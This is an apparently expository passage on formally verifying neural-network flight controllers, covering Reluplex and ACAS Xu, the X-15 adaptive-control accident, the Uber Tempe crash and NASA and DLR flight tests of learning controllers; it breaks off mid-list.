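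A verifier is a program that checks the claim that a network f maps every input in a region X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. It may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y) or stop without an answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if it proves every true claim.

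### A network with two units

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it outputs zero. The arithmetic is linear in either case, so any one combination of active and inactive units is easy to analyse, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

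Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The paper describes the output as always equal to the input, but its equations give y = |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative. Suppose x is an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. This is plainly true, but a verifier has to derive it from the network's parameters.

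The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's output, layer by layer. Since x lies in [−1, 1], each unit's output lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. The proof fails because the upper bound exceeds 1.5. The bounds are correct but loose, because the method allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting a unit into its two cases removes the looseness. If the first unit is active, x lies in [0, 1], the second unit outputs zero and y is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, x lies in [−1, 0] and y is again at most 1. Fixing the state of one unit also fixed the state of the other, which is why verifiers often need to check far fewer than 2ⁿ cases.

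A third method replaces the numbers with formulas. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these bounds, x cancels, which gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In deeper networks the linear bounds are still somewhat loose, so the best current verifiers combine them with splitting.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns. Its developers computed the best advice for a very large number of encounters and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

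Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the new advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

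Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear constraints. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the unit into cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, the slowest in 93 seconds, while none of the five general-purpose solvers the team tried solved more than three within four hours.

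They then checked ten properties that an engineer might actually want:

| Property | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
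| 3 and 4: with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5: with the intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent in three other regions | Each proved for one network | 83 hours |
| 7: with large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | |
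| 8: with large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The requirement was at fault in those cases. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy with the original table, which simulations had also shown. The team planned to correct it by retraining.

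### What verifiers can do in 2026

These problems are now easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The 2026 contest had eleven teams and 30 sets of problems, up from the eight teams and 25 sets that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

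Networks that process images are harder to verify, partly because the region X is hard to define. One set of problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. In these problems, a second network generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine programs settled all 60 problems. A proof of this kind covers every image the second network can produce, but a real camera can record others.

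The more common approach is to prove that no small change to the pixels of one photograph alters the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained for such proofs on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but the proof succeeded for only 66.0% when each pixel could change by 2 parts in 255. A similar network trained for changes of 8 parts in 255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%. A network for a landing camera would need much higher percentages on much larger images.

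The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can check a reported proof only if a competitor finds a counterexample or they built the problem with a known answer. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of producing proofs that other software could check. For now, an engineer who relies on a proof usually also relies on the verifier having no bugs.

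### From one answer to a whole flight

Property 3 ensures that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It doesn't establish that the turn comes early enough, or that the network won't reverse it a second later. Each piece of advice moves the aircraft, and the new position becomes the next input. To prove that the aircraft avoids a collision, a verifier has to analyse the network and the equations of motion together as a closed loop.

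The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes the set Rₜ of all situations that can arise at time t from a given set of starting situations. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the task as showing that no unsafe state is reachable up to a chosen time. In practice most verifiers compute a set larger than Rₜ, and the excess builds up from step to step. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), such an analysis proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet. When the researchers allowed slightly more variation in how the aircraft move, the computed set included a near mid-air collision. They restored the proof by retraining the networks to raise alerts more often.

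Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as two aircraft at the same height less than 500 feet apart. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 groups and computed what could have preceded each group, one second at a time. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded position, speed and heading before passing them to the network. If a chain of earlier situations reached back to a point where the other aircraft was still beyond the system's range of ten nautical miles, they had found a route to a collision.

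Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and a drone that follows every instruction immediately, all of which favoured the system. Their search still found collisions, usually in less than a minute, and these also occurred when they replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, a faster intruder approached from behind. The drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

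They then restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another case in which the original networks allowed a collision. A thousand feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, so the proof does not cover the speeds at which an air taxi flies. The analysis also checks the separation only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,000 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,000 feet between checks. That is twice the width of the circle they must stay out of, so they could cross it without the analysis registering a collision. Bak and Tran say that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

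They also tested how well random simulation finds the same failures. Each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height produced an average of 17 collisions. Across 100 batches, no collision occurred with the drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one, also at equal height, with the drone flying at 882 feet per second. An engineer who had only the simulations might have concluded that faster drones were safe.

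Both analyses cover a limited encounter. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) aims to prove safety for unlimited time by separating the reasoning about the aircraft's motion from the check on the network. Its case studies include a network that steers an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

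Such results can also be too pessimistic. As *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out, reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe even if the only danger comes from one pattern of acceleration that aircraft are very unlikely to follow. If the intruder can manoeuvre as well as the drone, the analysis can't guarantee safety, because the intruder could chase the drone. A chase is unlikely in ordinary traffic, but the possibility matters if someone might deliberately fly the intruder at the drone.

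### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it from the original 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on the aircraft.

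Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors in verifiers. Their systematic search found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims. They also constructed networks whose parameters made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Reluplex had the same weakness. Katz and colleagues monitored its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

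For a network such as those in ACAS Xu, rounding changes the advice only if two scores are almost equal, so it's unlikely to cause an accident by chance, but a dishonest supplier could arrange this on purpose. The natural protection is to prove each property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. The two-unit network's output never exceeds 1, well below the limit of 1.5. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem by running the network instead of reasoning about its layers, but the aircraft would then have to compute in the same way as the server.

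### Whether a proof requires fixed parameters

These proofs are probably the best technical argument against in-flight learning. Each proof applies only to particular parameter values and no longer holds when they change. In the two-unit network, for example, raising the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.6 makes y equal 1.6 at x = 1, so the claim becomes false. A fixed network's proof remains valid as long as the memory storing its parameters stays intact.

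But the proof also takes the input as given. If a false position report places an intruder off to one side when it is really straight ahead, property 3 does not apply, and the network may give advice that is correct for the false position. Robustness proofs cover only small input errors. Katz and colleagues examined five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At three points, changing the inputs by up to 0.1 each never altered the advice. At the other two, the advice was secure against changes of up to 0.025 but not 0.05. An attacker spoofing a sensor can introduce larger errors, so fixing the network's parameters gives no protection against spoofing.

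Designers can also answer the first part of the argument by proving the property for a whole set of parameters. Suppose the two-unit network outputs y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and both weights can change in flight. Splitting into cases shows that y never exceeds the larger weight. The claim therefore holds for all weights between 0 and 1.5, and the network can learn freely within that range. Plain interval bounds would give only y ≤ w₁ + w₂, which is too loose to prove the claim even for the starting weights of 1 and 1.

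*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. It computes a region of parameters for which the policy chooses only safe actions. If an update would leave that region, the method moves it back inside, as projection does in an adaptive controller. Interval bounds loosen as the network gets deeper, which shrinks the region, and tighter bounds take more computation. Someone also has to specify which actions are safe in which states, which is a more serious difficulty for aircraft. A broken rotor may change which actions are safe, and unexpected damage is the main reason to have a controller learn in flight.

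Sets of parameters are useful for fixed networks too. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a way to enclose all the parameters that training could have produced if up to k training examples had been different, which could limit the effect of poisoning. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) concerns whether any fault of a stated kind in the stored parameters, such as a flipped bit, can push the output into an unsafe region. A narrow range around each parameter would not cover bit flips, because a single flip can turn 0.5 into about 10³⁸.

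A changed network doesn't always need an entirely new proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the case splits from an earlier proof when the new network differs only slightly. This suits updates between flights better than learning that changes the parameters many times a second. For learning that fast, a designer can leave the network unverified and instead prove that a fixed monitor will override it in time, provided the monitor's readings are accurate.

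## What accident investigations show

The theorems and proofs described so far hold under stated assumptions, and accident investigators look for the assumption that failed. They have had very few accidents involving adaptive controllers to study. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of X-15 flight 3-65-97 as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Specialists still disagree about whether the adaptation caused the accident.

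The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. It could fly at more than six times the speed of sound and climb above nearly all of the atmosphere before gliding back to land, about 12 minutes after release. NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s. Two had conventional controllers, and the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke apart on its way down from about 266,000 feet, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

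### How the MH-96 set its gain

In thin air the tail surfaces have little effect, so the controller needs a high gain, meaning that it moves them a long way to correct a small error. The same gain would make the aircraft unstable in thick air. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the MH-96 kept the gain as high as the control loop could tolerate, with a gain margin of almost zero. It did not use a table of gains for different airspeeds.

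The error that the controller corrected was the difference between the pitch or roll rate that the pilot commanded with the stick and the rate that the gyroscopes measured. A separate circuit, the gain changer, adjusted the gain in three steps:

1. A filter picked out the part of the signal near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate by itself.
2. A rectifier turned this into a voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation.
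3. The circuit compared the voltage with a fixed reference. If the voltage was lower, motors raised the gain, and if it was higher, they reduced it.

The gain therefore settled where the loop sustained a small, steady oscillation, which engineers call a limit cycle. When the aircraft descended into thicker air, the oscillation grew and the MH-96 lowered the gain. This protected it better against drift than the one-gain controller analysed earlier, which could only raise its gain. But the MH-96's only information about the aircraft was the size of this oscillation.

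Other signals could make the gain changer set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements all contain some of the frequency that the filter picked out, so they made the gain too low. This seldom mattered in the atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. A large, slow signal pushed the electronics to their limits, which kept the filter from detecting the oscillation, and the gain then rose past the point of stability.

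The gain also controlled the small rockets, called reaction controls, that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. The MH-96 switched them on when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%, a design that assumed a high gain meant thin air. A false drop in gain could therefore switch the rockets off where the pilot had no other means of control. Engineers had encountered this problem on the ground. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain enough to disengage the rockets. The engineers reduced the effect of stick movements on the gain changer and altered the switching logic. These changes addressed one cause of false drops, but the gain still controlled the rockets.

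### Flight 3-65-97

The table gives the times of the main events in seconds after release from the B-52, converted from those in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | An electric motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 81 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments |
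| 93–113 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks further than planned, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 164 | Ground control tells him he is over the top of the climb |
| 178 | He changes to a left-hand stick that works the rockets directly |
| 226 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 234 | He reports a spin |
| 263 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 270 | The tail surfaces start to oscillate at their maximum speed |
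| 287 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical noise reached the gain changer and repeatedly drove the gain down. The rockets stayed off for almost all of the flight above the atmosphere, and no light in the cockpit indicated this. By bad luck, according to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets had just come back on each time Adams had a manoeuvre to perform, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

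After the peak, the pilot seems to have noticed a control problem, since he changed to the other stick. He had earlier switched his main attitude instrument to a second mode, used for precise tracking, and Barshi and colleagues think he then responded to it as though it were in its normal mode. He turned the nose further away from the direction of flight until the aircraft was travelling sideways at about 240,000 feet. It began to spin there, half a minute after ground control had told him he was in "real good shape". Working rockets under automatic control would have resisted the turn.

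The spin then affected two automatic functions. Large stick commands and fast rotation kept the gain changer from detecting the small oscillation, so every gain rose to its maximum. Another circuit disconnected the yaw gyroscope if its reading exceeded 20 degrees per second, because the circuit's designer had assumed that only a failed gyroscope could give such a reading. The aircraft really was turning that fast, so the circuit disconnected a working gyroscope, and the controller stopped damping the yaw about ten seconds into the spin.

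Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. The air was thickening quickly, so the gain should have fallen, but it stayed high. The tail surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Because the X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet.

### Simulating the flight with a modern controller

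In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested a possible explanation in simulation. They took the aircraft's aerodynamic properties from flight records, wind-tunnel measurements and theoretical calculations, and modeled the MH-96 from published descriptions. In place of the pilot, they used an automatic controller that followed the planned altitude and speed.

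The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spinning dive. The adaptive gain also showed limit-cycle behaviour. Two events did not match the real flight. The wing-rocking stayed within its planned limits, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did.

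Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller that adds model-reference adaptive control to fixed gains chosen for many flight conditions. Before adapting, the controller subtracts the part of the error caused by a tail surface reaching the end of its travel, so that it doesn't learn from commands the aircraft could not carry out. With the same simulated failure, the modern controller recovered and completed the flight. Dydek and colleagues conclude that it would have flown all the programme's roughly 200 flights safely.

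The simulation supports only the claim that the modern design can cope with the loss of most of one tail surface. The flight traces that Thompson and Welsh published in 1970 suggest a different failure. They show that noise drove the gains down, that the rockets were switched off, and that both tail surfaces moved together through the full 20 degrees in the final oscillation. Dydek and colleagues list the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder as the aircraft's only controls, so their model did not include the rockets. Their simulation also used an automatic pilot, which cannot misread an instrument. The team worked partly from radio transcripts because they believed that no recorded data from the flight were available.

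Another problem with the model is that Dydek and colleagues limited how far the actuators could move each surface, to 30 degrees either way, but mention no limit on speed. On the real aircraft, the surfaces were moving as fast as they could when control was lost. A later version of the study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), again describes a controller that allows for limits on how far the surfaces can move. Such a controller may not handle limits on their speed.

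### Filters and slow actuators

A 2017 analysis in the *Journal of Aircraft* attributed the loss of control to structural filters whose design ignored the limit on how fast the servos, which carry the controller's commands to the tail, can move. It concluded that the adaptation was not a causal factor. A related study, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), draws on reconstructed flight data and on analysis and simulation of the MH-96, and also covers the electrical power and instrument failures. Reconstructed flight data are a better starting point than an assumed tail failure, although a simulation still has to supply whatever the recordings lack.

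A structural filter removes the frequencies at which the airframe bends. Without one, the controller would respond to these vibrations and could amplify them. The conventional controller had already made the X-15's tail surfaces resonate in flight. The MH-96 used much higher gains, so it needed a very deep filter. According to NASA, this filter delayed the signal enough to cause limit cycles. The engineers found an acceptable compromise only after lowering the whole range of gains.

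A surface moving at its maximum speed adds a further delay. Using the published figures, a surface moving at 26 degrees per second takes about 1.5 seconds to travel through 20 degrees and back. If the controller demanded a smooth oscillation with the same period but twice the amplitude, the surface would move towards the demanded position at full speed and reverse only when it got there. The reversal would come a sixth of a cycle late, or about a quarter of a second. A larger demand would lengthen the delay, up to a quarter of a cycle. Engineers who checked the filter with surfaces that always kept up would have missed this delay, and a controller designed to run with almost no margin had little room for it.

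This explains why the loop was unstable at such a high gain. A controller with the same filter and a gain fixed at that value would probably have oscillated too, so in that sense the adaptation was not the cause. But the gain was at its maximum because the gain changer had raised it during the spin and failed to reduce it afterwards. The adaptive gain had also switched off the rockets earlier in the flight. A conventional controller might have had the same trouble with filters and slow surfaces, but it would have entered the dive with a different gain, because no designer would have fixed the gain at its maximum for a dive into thick air.

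Thompson and Welsh came to a similar view. They listed changes that could have prevented the final oscillation without changing the adaptation, such as faster servos or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. But they wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Their verdict seems the fairest. Barshi and colleagues also name the design of the adaptive gain as a contributing factor, and they attribute the aircraft's destruction to the oscillations that the control system induced.

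They also identify points where people could have interrupted the sequence. Managers had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment they did not consider critical to the flight. Ground control had clear signs of malfunction within a minute of the first arcing and could have abandoned the mission. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks. Doing so would probably have prevented the final oscillation, but he had an extremely high workload by then and apparently forgot.

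### The record over 65 flights

The MH-96 had made 65 flights by the end of the accident flight, including the programme's highest, to 354,200 feet. NASA counted two persistent failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. On the ground, technicians found eight more failed electronic components. Either the second of two parallel channels had raised its gain to compensate, or the fault had no effect in flight. Pilots preferred the adaptive controller above the atmosphere and during re-entry, but rated the two types of controller similarly in other phases of flight.

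On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the incident for which NASA published the traces, a modest pitch command triggered the loss of control because the pitch gain was at its maximum, far too high for the conditions. The pitch correction used all the tail's available movement and left none for roll. High gain and control surfaces at their limits occurred together again after the spin in 1967. Investigators can learn more from such incidents than from a count of component failures, because no component had failed.

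The number of accidents gives little information about the risk of adaptive control. The X-15-3 made 65 of the three aircraft's 199 flights, which at roughly 12 minutes each is about thirteen hours in the air. If both types of controller had been equally dangerous, the one fatal accident would still have had about a one-in-three chance of happening to the X-15-3. NASA did not give up on adaptive control. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15. It also accepts that the MH-96 contributed to the accident.

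### The test car in Tempe

The MH-96 adapted by a rule that engineers wrote and had no component trained on data. The most useful investigation of a learned component concerns a car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which published its report in 2019, used the car's logs to trace the software's computations almost moment by moment.

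| Seconds before impact | What the software computed |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her as "other", and the software predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | The classification changes to "vehicle", again with no predicted movement |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
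| 2.6 | It changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It is "bicycle" again, now fully in the car's path, and the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alarm and starts to slow down |

A learned component usually classifies objects in such a car, and here the classification was wrong throughout. But the sensors detected something on the road more than five seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. A car braking hard from that speed, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 28 metres, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds without braking. The car therefore had time to stop for any kind of object, provided that the software predicted the object would enter the lane.

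The prediction failed because of conventional design decisions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and treated it as newly detected. A person walking across a road moves more than a metre every second, so a few stored positions would have shown where she was heading, however the software classified her. The software also predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was, and it did not allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere other than at a crossing.

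Uber's engineers were also concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had the system hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually and alert the operator. In this crash, the delay took up most of the time left before impact. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late to stop the car, but, again assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it would have reduced the speed at which the car hit her from 39 miles per hour to below 20.

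Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, which left the human operator as the only backup. She had been looking at her phone and took hold of the steering wheel a fraction of a second before the impact. The Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

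Better training might have kept the label steady that night, but another unfamiliar object could have caused the same changes. Keeping the object's position history when its label changed would have protected against many such errors. Likewise, if a drone tracks other traffic by camera and its network alternates between "bird" and "aircraft", the tracker should keep the object's measured motion through every change of label. The lesson from the suppressed braking is harder to apply to aircraft, because a needless emergency manoeuvre in the air can be dangerous. Designers still have to decide what an aircraft does while its software checks an alarm, and continuing unchanged was the wrong choice in Tempe.

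### Learned components on drones and air taxis

Even if no investigator had ever blamed a learned component for an accident, that would be weak evidence that such components are safe. If accidents happen at random and none has occurred in N flight hours, only rates above about 3/N per hour can be ruled out with 95% confidence. N should include only hours in which a learned component could affect the controls. Ten thousand such hours without an accident would still be compatible with one accident every 3,300 hours. For the most critical functions on airliners, regulators expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours, and showing that in the same way would take three billion hours without an accident.

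Investigators may also fail to notice a learned component's part in an accident. In Tempe they had a log of every classification, and the X-15 transmitted its gains to the ground. A small drone may record its position and motor commands but discard the camera images and the network's outputs. If it flies into a crane, the record shows a normal flight up to the collision, and investigators may attribute the accident to the operator. If the component learns in flight, they would also need its parameters from the seconds before the crash.

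## Flight tests of controllers that adapt or learn in the air

In a flight test, engineers can choose the fault, introduce it at a safe height and remove it. They can also repeat a manoeuvre with the adaptation switched off, which is impossible after an accident such as the loss of the X-15. But the faults are usually milder than real ones, because test teams avoid damaging an aircraft with people on board.

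### NASA's F-15 with a frozen tail surface

The F-15 fighter has two moving tail surfaces, called stabilators, which provide most of its control in both pitch and roll. In early 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 with software that could simulate a jam by freezing the left stabilator at its normal position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees from it. NASA's test plan allowed only simulated control surface failures that were safe at subsonic speeds.

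With one stabilator frozen, moving the stick forward or back had half the usual effect on pitch and also rolled the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the stick movement produced more roll than pitch.

A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and three small neural networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. Each network was essentially a weighted sum of signals, such as the tracking error and the commands for the other axes. An update law could change the weights 80 times a second. The system therefore worked much like the adaptive controllers analysed earlier and used the same repairs: dead zones, a limit on each weight, and leakage proportional to the error.

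Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anything below 4 counts as good handling. Without a failure, both pilots gave precise tracking a 2. With the frozen stabilator, they gave these ratings for the same task:

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
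| Normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation brought no consistent improvement, partly because the pilots had already learned to compensate for the failure. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 with the networks off, once he had more practice with the failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This also made pitch and roll rise and fall together, so the flight data carried less information about which signal had caused an error, a practical case of poor excitation.

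Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and sustain it. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights from each flight into a model of the aircraft and varied them one at a time. The pitch network had started using the roll command to cancel unwanted pitching, and this distorted the aircraft's response in roll. Changing a single weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 could have corrected the distortion.

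That weight barely moved, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The engineers had made the dead zones 20% wider than the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. A dead zone protects a controller from drift, but this one also blocked the learning the aircraft needed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller one, but warn that it must not make the system too sensitive.

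Pitch control improved. Pilot A said the aircraft no longer felt sluggish in one of the tests, which is consistent with the measurements. The aircraft responded to faster stick movements than before, and the unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30%.

The differences between flights may matter more than the average rating. The three frozen positions should have given almost the same handling, yet Pilot B encountered the oscillation at two of them and not at the third. The same software, with nearly the same fault, had produced different weights depending on how the pilot flew. One successful test of such a controller is therefore weak evidence about the next flight.

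The networks ran on a single research processor. The fourfold-redundant flight-critical computers contained limits and safety monitors that could disengage the experimental system. In a later summary, Bosworth reported that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs, and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning. A pilot might well make such inputs in an emergency, so the monitors could turn off the adaptation just when damage made it useful.

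NASA also simulated a sudden loss of stability. Adaptation improved the stability margin in these tests, but the simulated fault had less effect than the engineers expected because the real aircraft was more stable than their model. Bosworth's summary names an F/A-18, tail number 853, as the aircraft for future adaptive research.

### A Cessna that learned its own controls

The F-15's networks corrected a controller that already had an approximate model of the aircraft. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology went further and tested a controller that started each trial with no model of the aircraft. They flew it on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that Delft operates as a research aircraft with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*,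 describe the flights of November 2022 and August 2023 as the first demonstration of reinforcement learning during flight on an aircraft in the CS-25 certification category. The team also published a shorter journal version, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, but the conference paper has more detail on what went wrong.

The controller contains no neural network. It assumes that over one very short step, changes in the aircraft's motion follow a simple rule:

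Δx(next) = F Δx + G Δδ

Here Δx is the latest change in the motion and Δδ is the change in a control surface's position. F describes how one change in motion carries over into the next, and G describes how strongly the surface affects the motion. The controller estimates both from flight data with recursive least squares, a method that revises its estimates after every measurement.

The reinforcement learning concerns the cost of an action. At each step the controller computes

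c = Q(y − yᵣ)² + Rδ²

where y is the measured pitch or roll rate, yᵣ is the commanded rate and δ is the surface position. A large Q penalises tracking errors and a large R penalises large surface movements. The controller then estimates the total future cost V, discounting later costs by a factor γ as in the standard form of reinforcement learning described earlier, and picks the surface movement that makes V smallest. With the nominal γ of 0.4, a cost five steps ahead counts for only one per cent. The controller approximates V by the expression XᵀPX, where X lists the aircraft's motion together with the commanded motion and P is a matrix of learned numbers. Once the controller has F, G and P, a fixed formula gives the next command.

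A trial had three phases:

1. **Model learning.** For 20 to 25 seconds the surfaces followed a preset test signal while the controller estimated F and G.
2. **Controller training.** The controller took over and learned P while it tried to follow a command. In the first successful trial this phase lasted 40 seconds.
3. **Assessment.** The aircraft had to follow another command, and the engineers measured how well it did so.

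In sequential learning, the controller finished each phase and froze the results before starting the next. In continuous learning, all three processes ran together after the opening test signal, so F, G and P kept changing until the end. The team added a small sine wave to the surface commands to provide persistent excitation, without which the estimates might not settle.

After each trial the engineers reset everything the controller had learned, so every trial tested learning from scratch and no bad estimate could carry over. But the published traces last only a minute or two, and the drift calculated earlier took more than thirteen minutes to become dangerous, so these trials provide little evidence about learning that runs for a whole flight.

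The list of 21 trials gives the following counts:

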